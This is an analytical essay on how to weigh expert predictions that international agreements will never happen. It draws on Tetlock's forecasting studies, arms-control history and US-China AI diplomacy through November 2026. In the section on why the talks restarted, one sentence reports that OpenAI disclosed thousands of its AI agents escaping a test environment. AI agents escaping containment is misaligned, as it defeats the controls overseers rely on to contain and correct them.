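The broad class gives a misleadingly precise estimate. On Laplace's assumptions, there is a 90 percent chance that its true success rate lies between about 46 and 70 percent, but the table leaves out most failed talks and includes many weapons that armies had little need for. The narrow class is closer to the official's question, but it has only one success in five cases, so the same calculation gives a range of 6 to 58 percent. The range should be wider still, because four of the five cases depended on relations between Washington and Moscow and so tended to succeed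 or fail together. Advisers could cite these five cases for either a one-in-ten or an even chance that a new limit will last.

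## How much weight does an expert's "never" deserve?

An official who has worked out a rough base rate will probably ask some experts next, and one of them may tell her the treaty will never happen. How far she should lower her estimate depends on how often such predictions are wrong. Nobody seems to have measured that for treaties, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock measured it for political and economic forecasts and published the results in 2005.

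### What became of events that experts ruled out

A single failed forecast is easy to excuse. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of his book (reproduced by Barnes & Noble), Tetlock gives the example of people who had expected American troops to find banned weapons in Iraq and later told everyone to be patient. He therefore collected enough forecasts for the peculiarities of each case to cancel out. *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007) reports that he recruited 284 people whose work included "commenting or offering advice on political and economic trends" and had 82,361 forecasts from them by 2003.

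According to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, each question offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground at the next election, holding its position or strengthening it. The expert divided ten points among the three, so giving an outcome no points meant he thought it would not happen. Tetlock then checked the experts' calibration and how well they discriminated, meaning whether they gave high probabilities to things that happened and low ones to things that did not.

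About 15 percent of the events that experts gave little or no chance happened anyway, and about 27 percent of their "sure things" did not. The writer Leonard Mlodinow reported these figures in a New York Times review of Tetlock and Gardner's later book, *Superforecasting* (2015). The journalist David Epstein gives matching figures in *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), but he describes the 15 percent as events that experts had called "impossible or nearly impossible". Both descriptions group events that experts ruled out with events they thought very unlikely, so the error rate for the ones they ruled out could be lower.

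The experts were overconfident, but their dismissals were still informative. Exactly one of the three outcomes had to happen each time, so a third of all the outcomes occurred. The outcomes the experts dismissed occurred at less than half that rate.

The 15 percent may also be too high for "never" statements in general, because Tetlock asked difficult questions. Collins reports an objection by the economist Bryan Caplan that the experts would have looked better if some of the questions had been silly, such as whether an economy would grow by a million percent. But a treaty that serious people argue about is probably more like Tetlock's questions than Caplan's.

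The error rate also depends on how rare the event is. In the smaller long-range exercises that Tetlock and colleagues scored in 2022, specialists in nuclear proliferation were wrong 2 percent of the time when they thought it more likely than not that a country would not become a nuclear power. Specialists in border disputes were wrong 9 percent of the time when they made the same kind of forecast about changes to national borders. Borders changed about twice as often as countries declared themselves nuclear powers, and that alone would make a forecast of no change more likely to be wrong.

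Another of Tetlock's results slightly favours people who doubt treaties. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that his experts, on average, overestimated the probability of change and underestimated the probability that things would stay as they were. Someone who predicts that states will not agree is predicting no change, and so is at least not making this common mistake.

Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who explain the world with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and tolerate doubt. Hedgehogs were more inclined to say "never", giving probabilities of 0 or 100 percent more often, but they were less accurate. When events surprised them, they changed their minds by 19 percent of the amount that the rules of probability required, compared with 59 percent for foxes. Forecasters who often appeared in the media tended to be more overconfident, and journalists like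 firm opinions, so a "never" quoted in a newspaper is more likely to come from a hedgehog.

The experts in Tetlock's study clearly beat a group of undergraduates, but they did little or no better than well-informed people from other fields and worse than simple statistical rules. Commentators often summarise the study as proof that experts do no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, but Tetlock and colleagues say that it did not show this and that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock called it a "somewhat dangerous misreading" to use his book as a reason for ignoring experts altogether.

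### Why forecasters in a tournament did better

Later forecasters' confidence matched their accuracy much more closely. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed three years of a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011. The data covered 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers on 344 questions, such as whether North Korea would test another nuclear device by a given date. On average the volunteers were 65.4 percent sure of their answers and right 63.3 percent of the time, a gap of 2.1 percentage points, though the paper's summary gives the gap as 3.

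Moore and colleagues also give comparable figures from Tetlock's 2005 study.

| Forecasters | Average overconfidence |
|---|---|
| Experts in 2005, long-term questions in their own field | Over 20 points |
| Experts in 2005, all questions | 12 points |
| Experts in 2005, short-term questions outside their field | About 3 points |
| Tournament volunteers working alone without training | 4.3 points |
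| Tournament volunteers in teams, with training | 0.7 points |

The two projects differed in several ways. The volunteers knew that the organisers would score them, and they could see their rank on a leaderboard. Some had an hour of training in probability, which roughly halved the overconfidence of those who worked alone. They could revise a forecast until the question closed, which took 114 days on average. They also had little to gain from bold claims, unlike experts who sell books or appear on television.

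Moore and colleagues say they cannot tell which of these mattered most. The volunteers were well calibrated from the start and did not improve with years of practice, which counts against regular feedback as the main explanation. The short deadlines probably explain a good deal, because Tetlock's experts, who had no leaderboard and no training, were about as well calibrated as the volunteers on short-term questions outside their own field. A prediction that states will never ban a weapon is much more like the long-term questions in an expert's own field, where overconfidence was worst.

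Even in the tournament, volunteers were right less often when they were certain than when they left a little doubt. They declared themselves completely sure in 7.8 percent of forecasts, and only 84 percent of those came true, compared with 90 percent of forecasts made with 95 percent confidence. Certainty was least reliable soon after a question opened, when there was most time for something to change.

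The 16 percent failure rate is close to the 15 percent in Tetlock's study, but that may be a coincidence. The agency had excluded events it considered less than 10 percent or more than 90 percent likely, so nobody had much reason to be certain at the outset.

### Correct predictions are easier to forget

Anecdotes give a much worse impression of experts than either study does, because few people retell the story of a failed negotiation that an expert foresaw. *The Failure Gap* (Ritholtz, 2026) describes a study of 2.4 million news articles, along with social media and online reviews, which found that people under-report failure in every field. In one example, glowing reviews of a painkiller cut people's estimates of its failure rate from 30 percent to 7 percent, when the true rate was 52 percent. None of this evidence concerned treaties, but there is no obvious reason they would be an exception.

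An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose governments make 100 attempts to control a technology by agreement, and 30 succeed. Before the outcomes are known, experts say "never" about 9 of the 30 that will succeed and 42 of the 70 that will fail.

| | Attempt succeeds | Attempt fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts say "never" | 9 | 42 | 51 |
| Experts do not say "never" | 21 | 28 | 49 |
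| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The experts said "never" 51 times and were wrong 9 times, or about 18 percent of the time. A writer who collects famous errors will find only those 9, which makes the experts appear to have been wrong every time. A more careful writer might also find 6 of the 42 correct predictions. The experts would then appear to have been wrong in 9 of 15 cases, or 60 percent, which is more than three times the true rate.

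Historians of successful treaties can make a different mistake, which is to treat the share of successes that experts had ruled out (9 of 30, or 30 percent) as the chance that a "never" is wrong. To estimate that chance, an official who has just heard an expert say "never" needs to know how many of the 51 such statements were wrong.

### What a "never" does to the odds

The same sum can be written as a Bayesian update, a method of revising a probability in the light of new evidence that takes its name from the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. Before hearing from the experts, the official puts the chance of success at the base rate of 30 percent. She also knows that experts say "never" before 30 percent of successes (9 of 30) and before 60 percent of failures (42 of 70). After hearing a "never", her estimate should be:

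(0.30 × 0.30) / (0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.09 / 0.51, or about 18 percent

The calculation is easier in odds. The odds of success start at 3 to 7. Experts are twice as likely to say "never" before a failure as before a success, so hearing it halves the odds to 3 to 14, which is again 18 percent. If they were equally likely to say it before either, she should stay at 30 percent. When they don't say "never", she should raise her estimate to 43 percent, because 21 of the 49 attempts they did not write off succeeded.

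The right answer therefore depends on both the expert and the base rate. The middle column below is for the experts in the example, and the last column is for much better hypothetical experts, who say "never" ten times as often before failures as before successes.

| Base rate | After "never" from the experts in the example | After "never" from much better experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1% |
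| 30% | 18% | 4% |
| 60% | 43% | 13% |

If the base rate of agreement is 30 percent, an expert's "never" lowers the chance below 1 percent only if experts say it more than 42 times as often before failures as before successes. Nothing in Tetlock's results suggests that political experts are that good. The base rate for technology agreements is also very uncertain, and that uncertainty can easily matter more than anything an expert says.

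Several experts who all say "never" deserve more weight than one, but only if they have different reasons. If two experts in the example reached their views independently, the official should halve the odds twice, which leaves a chance of about 10 percent. If one was repeating the other, the chance should stay at 18 percent. Tetlock similarly told 80,000 Hours that the more diverse the forecasters' viewpoints are, the more extreme their combined forecast should be compared with their individual ones. Tschoegl and Armstrong warn, however, that unstructured groups of experts become more confident without becoming more accurate.

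### "Not soon" and "never"

Some people who say "never" mean only that the chance is too small to bother with. In Tetlock's long-range exercises, forecasters answered zero 65 percent of the time, partly because they had to round very small chances down. But a small chance each year can add up to a large one over many years.

Suppose that states have a 3 percent chance of agreeing on a treaty in any given year. For there still to be no treaty after five years, the other 97 percent has to come up five times in a row, and the chance of that is 0.97 multiplied by itself five times, or 86 percent. That leaves 14 percent for a treaty. In general, if *p* is the chance in one year:

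chance within *n* years = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Years | Chance of a treaty at 3% a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 53% |
| 50 | 78% |

A sceptic who predicts that there will be no treaty within five years is very likely to be right. If he extends the prediction to 25 years, he is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, even though he has judged each year in the same way.

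When Tetlock and colleagues compared their forecasters' estimates for 5, 10 and 25 years, most of those who had put the 5-year chance of an event at 10 percent or more had raised it too little for the longer periods. The researchers think people may cling to their first number. If so, an expert can judge the next few years well and still be wrong to conclude "never". In 1984 The Economist saw no "early prospect" of a chemical weapons treaty, and it was right for eight years. The CIA dismissed a missile deal in 1981 and was also right at first, but was proved wrong by 1987.

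The 18 percent in the earlier example also needs a deadline. If it covers ten years, it works out to about 2 percent a year, and the chance over 25 years would be 38 percent.

These calculations assume that the yearly chance stays the same, which it seldom does. A new leader can raise it suddenly, as Gorbachev did in 1985, and a war can cut it to almost nothing. The forecaster may also be unsure whether there is any chance at all. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the obstacles are permanent, which would make the yearly chance zero, and that otherwise the yearly chance is 6 percent. Her estimate for the first year is still 3 percent, but her estimate for 25 years falls from 53 percent to 39 percent.

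If 25 years then pass without a treaty, she should raise the probability that the obstacles are permanent from 50 to 82 percent. A refusal that has lasted for decades therefore deserves more weight than it did when it was new. India's statement that it would never sign the nuclear test ban is stronger evidence after thirty years than it was in 1996.

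## What errors recur in the failed predictions?

The sceptics who were wrong about agreements on missiles, ozone and chemical weapons mostly made one or more of six mistakes. An official who hears an expert call an agreement impossible can look for these mistakes in the expert's reasoning, as well as checking his track record. But many sceptics who were right reasoned in the same way, so finding one of the six is often weak evidence that a forecast is wrong. Mistakes are also easy to spot in an old prediction once the outcome is known, and nobody has tested whether these six would have identified the bad forecasts in advance.

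### Treating a government's position as permanent

One recurring error is to treat a government's first refusal as final. In July 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft fly over their territory, and Moscow refused two weeks later. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American defence research organisation CNA, calls the proposal an "immediate failure". Yet in 1992 Russia signed an Open Skies Treaty that allowed such flights, although both Russia and the United States have since left it. The CIA made the same error when it dismissed a missile deal in 1981, as did anyone who thought India's early objections to cutting HFCs would never change.

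Governments often change position when their leaders change. For her thesis, *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2014) collected agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007 and found that leadership changes and public unrest both made an agreement more likely. She argues that upheaval makes a country's intentions less certain, so a rival that had expected only deception may think a closely inspected deal is worth the risk. Her book of the same name (Vaynman, 2026) expands the argument and covers the INF Treaty and the Iran nuclear deal.

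However, India still refuses to sign the comprehensive test ban and the United States still refuses to join the mine ban, although both countries have changed governments several times. Anyone who assumed those refusals were permanent reasoned as the CIA did in 1981, and has been right so far. Even a position that has outlasted several leaders can change. Soviet resistance to intrusive inspections lasted through five leaders, from Stalin to Chernenko, before Gorbachev gave it up. Assuming that a refusal is permanent therefore does not distinguish good forecasts from bad ones.

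### Assuming that every state must join

A treaty can often go ahead without the states that object to it. France and China stayed out of the 1963 test ban, and the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the mine ban. Egel and Vaynman point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (2021) that the Australia Group has made progress without Russia in controlling exports for chemical and biological weapons.

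The sceptics who were right could usually show that an important country had the power to block an agreement as well as a reason to object. India's refusal was enough to keep the comprehensive test ban out of force, because the treaty names India among the countries that must ratify it. In the plastics talks, the chairman wants a result that everybody can accept. Forecasters can look up such rules, so this pattern is more useful than most for telling good forecasts from bad. The rules are not a perfect guide, because supporters of the mine ban avoided a veto by moving to another forum.

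A country's absence can also make an agreement much less effective. Egel and Vaynman think that agreements among many states work best when the danger could come from anywhere and compliance is a small burden for most members. When the danger comes mainly from one or two rivals, they recommend negotiating with those rivals directly.

### Judging only the strictest version of a deal

Governments that reject a complete ban may accept a narrower one, as they did with nuclear tests in 1963 and blinding lasers in 1995. Forecasters who consider only the complete ban will miss this possibility. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, suspects that people who worry about AI make a similar mistake. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she writes that they tend to treat a regulation as worthless if it would not stop every dangerous project, though she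 calls this a "weak guess" that may be unfair.

Sceptics who were right tended to avoid jumping from "no strict agreement" to "no agreement" by saying which kind of agreement they thought was impossible. In 2015 John Kerry ruled out binding emissions targets like Kyoto's but still expected a deal, and he was right about both. This is probably the most useful of the six patterns, because a forecaster can check a prediction for that jump.

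### Assuming that verification and substitutes will not improve

In May 1954 Eisenhower told his advisers that accepting a pause in nuclear tests could put the Russians "on the spot", but he was reluctant to overrule the US Atomic Energy Commission, and no pause followed. According to the National Security Archive, the debate changed in 1958, when his science advisers argued that a ban could be verified and the Soviet Union called for a pause. Both countries stopped testing late that year and did not resume until 1961.

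Checking can become easier even without better instruments. Egel and Vaynman write that early Soviet leaders feared that openness would expose military secrets and make people doubt the Soviet system, but that their successors worried less about this by the mid-1980s. Substitutes can also arrive sooner than expected once a treaty gives companies a market for them, as those for CFCs probably did.

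Britain said in 1968 that a ban on biological weapons could not be verified, and that is still true 58 years later. Anyone can grow germs in an ordinary laboratory, whereas a missile silo is visible from space. That difference helps in judging which objections about verification will last, but it would not have settled every case in advance. In 1958 small underground nuclear tests also seemed almost impossible to tell from earthquakes, but sensors have improved greatly since then, so even a sound technical objection can become outdated.

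### Extrapolating from the last failure

During the first American and Soviet talks on limiting long-range missiles, known as SALT, a writer in The New York Review of Books called the Baruch Plan the first of four lost chances to control nuclear weapons and said of SALT, "I fear it too will be lost." In 1972 the talks produced a treaty on missile defences and a cap on the number of long-range missiles. The fear had some basis, however. Trachtenberg (2025) notes in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that the Soviet Union greatly expanded its force of large missiles after signing.

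People also take past cheating as a sign that new agreements are impossible. Egel and Vaynman give the example of a Soviet radar station at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that broke the missile-defence treaty. Many Americans wanted the violation resolved before any new deal. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in 1987 anyway, and Moscow did not address the violation until 1989.

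A recent failure to agree is a much better guide to the next meeting than to the next twenty years. Someone who expected the 2025 plastics meeting to fail because the 2024 meeting had failed would have been right, and so would someone who expected another delay to the shipping rules in 2026. The forecasters who were wrong also extrapolated from the last failure, but over longer periods.

The reasons the earlier talks failed also matter. The New York Review writer argued that American officials made the Baruch Plan less generous as they revised it, until it looked to Moscow like a scheme for American domination. Moscow's rejection of such a plan is weak evidence that it would have rejected a fairer one, although Stalin would probably have refused that too.

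### Ignoring what trade, money and threats can buy

A government that dislikes a treaty may still join to get something else it wants. India and China agreed to join the Montreal Protocol after rich countries promised to help pay for new chemicals, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of air strikes. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran for breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty and offered to lift them if it complied. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme under a deal that let the other parties restore the sanctions if it broke the limits. The United States left that deal in 2018.

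Pressure can also stop an agreement. The United States threatened supporters of the shipping rules with sanctions, and in this case the optimists had failed to allow for pressure. Sometimes pressure makes little difference. India did not sign the test ban even after the United States imposed sanctions over its 1998 nuclear tests, so a forecaster who ignored pressure would still have been right about India. It is useful for forecasters to consider who can pay or threaten others, and whether they support or oppose the agreement.

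### Predictions that serve a purpose

Some people call a deal impossible because they do not want it. The strategist Colin Gray concluded in a 1992 book that arms control had never worked "because it never can". He described a paradox in which the more countries want to fight each other, the less interest they have in limiting their weapons. Trachtenberg, a former senior Pentagon official, argued similarly in June 2025 that China and Russia want to overturn the world order that the United States defends, and that these opposing goals make "meaningful arms control impossible". His prediction is also an argument for his policy, because he wants the United States to modernise its nuclear weapons faster and warns that hopes of arms control will cause further delay.

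Gray is not necessarily wrong, but history counts against the general claim that countries with opposing goals cannot make a deal. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), successful agreements have usually served several purposes at once. Supporters of the 1972 missile-defence treaty used it to pursue disarmament, stability and an advantage over the other side. The INF Treaty is also hard to reconcile with Gray's paradox, because two rivals had scrapped a whole class of missiles under it by the time his book came out.

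The word "meaningful" makes Trachtenberg's prediction hard to disprove, because he could dismiss any future agreement as meaningless. His prediction is conditional on Russia and China continuing to see the United States as the main obstacle to global supremacy, but it is hard to say when that would stop being true. Chatham House, a British think tank, calls cooperation on AI "near impossible" but adds that a crisis might change this, if doing nothing became clearly more politically damaging than acting together. That view is also pessimistic, but it is easier to check against events.

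It also helps to compare people's public and private statements. In 1981 Margaret Thatcher publicly welcomed the zero option but, by her own later account, hoped Moscow would refuse it. People writing in private can have motives too. For example, Richard Benedick's confidential briefing on the ozone talks was meant to persuade a superior.

The best evidence of whether sceptics were sincere is how they respond when the obstacle disappears. Someone who sincerely thought a treaty was impossible because Moscow would refuse inspectors should become more hopeful when Moscow accepts them. Some American officials found new objections instead. This test works only after the other side has changed its mind, which is too late for anyone deciding whether to begin talks.

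Predictions about rivals can also serve commercial interests. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies used warnings about China to win contracts and oppose regulation. It reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched a huge project to build human-level AI, and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". Transformer accepts that some people who talk of a race sincerely believe in it.

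If someone has a motive for making a prediction, that is a reason to check it, but it doesn't show that the prediction is false. India's ambassador opposed the test ban and said India would never sign it, and India never has. Her statement was more reliable than an outsider's because she spoke for the government that would decide.

### Do people underestimate restraint?

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues that people are too pessimistic about controlling technology because they rarely notice the technologies that nobody built. People remember new weapons and failed treaties, but few hear about abandoned projects. Those who do tend to assume that the project could never have worked and that governments would otherwise have raced to build it, so they underestimate how common restraint has been.

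Maas notes that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up weapons designed to spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases, although he says that many need much more analysis.

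An obvious objection is that many of these technologies were not worth building. A nuclear-powered aircraft was expensive and dangerous, and no general needed a bomb as large as Teller's. Maas also lists early electric cars. He says they lost out partly because drivers thought petrol cars more masculine, but poor batteries are a more likely explanation. He accepts that governments dropped some projects because they seemed too costly or unlikely to work. Grace includes nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the technologies that people have held back, then adds "or maybe these just aren't useful".

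AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter definition that answers part of this objection. A case counts only if someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm to others, or for another reason that did not directly affect them. The project has studied three candidates:

- cooling the planet artificially, which might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much
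- nuclear power, which Italy banned and which American safety rules made about ten times as expensive to build
- deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines, which might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month

These technologies clearly had value, but AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* acknowledges that it is unclear who would have received it. Earlier vaccines, for example, would have benefited society but might not have earned their makers much more. AI Impacts considers this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that anyone resisted a strong temptation to pursue the technologies.

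The reply weakens Maas's argument but does not defeat it. Experts who thought a technology was inevitable were still wrong if it turned out not to be worth building. But such cases give little reason to expect restraint over a technology that is plainly worth building. A list of abandoned projects also cannot show how often restraint happens, because it leaves out the tempting technologies that people built.

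Restraint also doesn't require an international agreement. National regulators, scientists and protesters held back the three technologies that AI Impacts studied, and Grace notes that countries have barely pursued human cloning even though they did not explicitly coordinate. These cases are consistent with a prediction that states will never sign a treaty.

### How pessimism can fulfil itself

A belief that a deal is hopeless can be self-fulfilling if it stops officials from proposing one. This may have happened with the hydrogen bomb. In The New York Review of Books, McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, examined the American decision to build it.

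In October 1949, weeks after the United States detected the first Soviet atomic test, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi suggested inviting all countries to promise not to develop a hydrogen bomb. They argued that the deal would not need inspectors, because any country that developed the bomb would have to test it, and others would probably detect the test. Bundy found no record that anyone asked them to explain further, and officials never studied the idea. At a seven-minute meeting in January 1950, President Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build the bomb. When they said yes, he replied, "we have no choice." Neither government asked the other whether there was an alternative.

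Three of the most important advisers, Acheson, Lilienthal and Oppenheimer, had worked on the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy and had watched the Soviet Union reject it. Oppenheimer warned a colleague that any proposal less strict than that plan would cause too much argument in Washington to be approved in time. Bundy believed the United States may have missed a great opportunity.

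To show that pessimism had really prevented an agreement, a historian would need evidence of three things:

1. Somebody had a workable proposal.
2. Officials dropped it because they thought it was hopeless, and would otherwise have wanted it.
3. The other side might have accepted it.

Fermi and Rabi's idea probably meets the first condition. The evidence for the second is mixed, because extreme secrecy kept most people out of the debate and several advisers simply wanted the bomb. The evidence for the third is the weakest. Bundy found no sign that Soviet leaders hesitated to build their own bomb, and he thought Truman made the right decision on the choice his advisers gave him. Nobody tested the pessimistic view, so the case doesn't show that it was false.

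Reagan proposed the zero option despite his officials' doubts, and Moscow eventually accepted it, so their pessimism did not become self-fulfilling. An offer can therefore be worth making even when most experts expect a refusal. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that a powerful new technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible, although most of them still fail. Officials who wait until a deal looks likely may miss that period.

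Several writers now worry that talk of an AI race is self-fulfilling. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* argues that this talk, and the lobbying that goes with it, creates the competition it describes. Transformer reports that after the United States declared in 2025 that it was in a race for global dominance in AI, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the statement made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This remark is only a small piece of evidence and doesn't show that Chinese policy changed.

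An experiment can test part of the idea. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* asked 42 people to estimate the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half of them first imagined being the American president and having just learned of a Chinese breakthrough in AI. Thinking about a crisis may have made people expect more cooperation, whereas a self-fulfilling prophecy would require them to expect less. But the group was tiny and came from one online channel, and estimating what governments would do is very different from deciding whether to make an offer. Records of what officials in both countries considered and rejected would be much better evidence, but governments usually keep those secret for decades.

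## What has been predicted about AI agreements, and what has happened?

On 20 September 2026 The Economist forecast that distrust would defeat attempts by the United States and China to cooperate on artificial intelligence. Within a week the two governments announced a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. Neither promised to limit anything it builds. Most forecasts made since 2023 have turned out similarly. Those that ruled out any agreement were wrong, while those that ruled out binding limits have been right so far, although the oldest of these is less than three years old.

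### Forecasts that the two countries would not cooperate

The Economist's article appeared in both the Hindustan Times and ChinaTechNews as *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). The summary in the Hindustan Times was less definite than the headline, saying only that big progress at the leaders' coming summit was "unlikely". The full text, in ChinaTechNews, said the leaders might issue parallel statements about shared dangers, such as AI running out of control or helping bioterrorists.

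Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, said in the same article that he was "not that optimistic" about anything beyond a statement of principles. He thought the two governments might each act on their own and perhaps share more information, but were unlikely to agree on concrete joint steps, such as a working group of officials. He added that progress might need "some accident or crisis". Chatham House had also made an exception for an accident or crisis when it called cooperation on AI "near impossible".

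Ten days earlier, the Bloomberg column *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) described a "prevailing assumption" that "cooperation with Beijing on frontier AI risks is impossible". This is better evidence than a recalled prediction, because Thorbecke wrote it before the summit. But she was arguing against the assumption and named nobody who held it, and writers can easily exaggerate how common a view is when they are arguing against it. She saw a "narrow opening" for talks that would show each side what the other feared.

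Other sceptics doubted only that governments would accept limits. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful" in his essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that any government worried enough about AI to want such a treaty would also believe that if it fell a few months behind, it might never catch up.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 6 October 2026) predicted that China "will not agree" to a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it "permanently in second place". Salib and Goldstein do think a deal that binds both countries is possible if the United States is prepared to threaten "throttling". An American official made a similar argument in 1981, writing that Moscow would scrap its missiles only if it feared that American ones were coming.

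Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wrote *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Fortune, 15 September 2026). She thought the two countries were unlikely to agree soon on surveillance, censorship, military use or the values that AI should serve. But she argued that they could still agree on when to slow down, because neither would gain from a catastrophe and each could make cheating risky for the other. The United States and the Soviet Union also distrusted each other in 1987, and they wanted inspectors for that reason.

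### Forecasts that they could

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was the most confident optimist. He told Fortune on 12 September that if Trump and Xi reached a deal on AI, both should win the Nobel Peace Prize. "I don't think this is hard," he said, and suggested a single page would be enough. Altman was lobbying as well as forecasting. In 2017, he had reportedly cited the threat of Chinese AI when asking Washington for money.

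Researchers at Fudan University (2026) wrote in May that the long-term prospects for cooperation "remain promising". Godek and Elmgren argue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that Washington and Beijing can keep up talks about shared risks if they meet regularly, stick to a narrow subject and both see some value in the talks. Their model is the two countries' military talks on safety at sea. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because China called off those meetings in 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

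Some forecasters avoided taking a side. The headline of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) continues "Don't count them out either," so no outcome could prove it wrong.

### The talks that lapsed after 2024

The United States and China first signed the same declaration on AI risks in November 2023, at a summit in Bletchley Park, England. According to *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, the declaration covered dangers in cybersecurity, biotechnology and misinformation. It set no binding limits. The same month, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California to open official talks on AI. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* forecast lasting progress if the two sides focused on a few concrete problems, and a "ritual airing of grievances" if they did not.

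American and Chinese officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. China-US Focus reported that "as expected" they produced no decisions and no joint statement. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady its overall relationship with the United States, much as it had once used climate talks. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted a specialised discussion of AI safety. Seth Center, who led the American team, later complained that China's "scripted" diplomacy did not suit such a new subject.

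Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, said at the time that the real test would be whether the talks continued. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reported in August 2024 that a Chinese press release pointed to another round. But the two governments held no more official AI talks for two years, so by Toner's standard the talks failed.

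Before the talks lapsed, Biden and Xi did agree on one principle, affirming in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was political and had no means of verification, and it required little of either country, since neither had proposed handing that decision to a machine. Still, a 2023 prediction that the United States and China would agree on nothing about AI was wrong within about a year.

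### How the talks restarted

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and he and Xi agreed to restart the dialogue. American officials wanted at least one full round of AI talks before Xi's return visit in September. Their priority was a joint working group of technical experts with the authority to negotiate.

They did not get that round. After several delays, the two governments added AI to a trade meeting between US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry called this the two sides' "first dialogue" on AI within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

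The Economist had good reasons to be pessimistic then. On 8 September two American security agencies accused Chinese companies of systematically extracting data from American AI models, probably with their government's knowledge. China replied that the practice was normal in the industry and threatened to retaliate if the United States punished the companies. Four days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a worldwide slowdown in AI development. Trump rejected the idea because he believed the United States was ahead, and Chinese state media called it a ploy to hold China back.

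The summit in Washington, from 23 to 25 September, nevertheless produced two commitments on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists them together as the seventh of eight results. The governments agreed to hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Associated Press wrote in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), published by ABC News, that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs but that analysts considered the smaller steps worthwhile.

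One plausible reason why the sceptics underestimated what the leaders would agree to is that China had often demanded easier access to American chips before it would discuss AI. The Economist's article itself quoted an adviser to the Chinese government who thought this might no longer be necessary, because Chinese companies had released a run of impressive models since April. The adviser seems to have been right, since Xi discussed AI with Trump three days after the United States tightened its chip rules again on 16 November.

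The other possible reason is the "accident or crisis" that Jiang had mentioned. Over the summer, OpenAI disclosed that thousands of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment, and in September a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control". The escape may help explain why the leaders chose a channel for incidents, but it can't be why they restarted the talks, because they had already decided to do that in May.

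### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not mention limits.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC afterwards they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Trump also spoke out against strong regulation that day. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts his warning that rules could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control.

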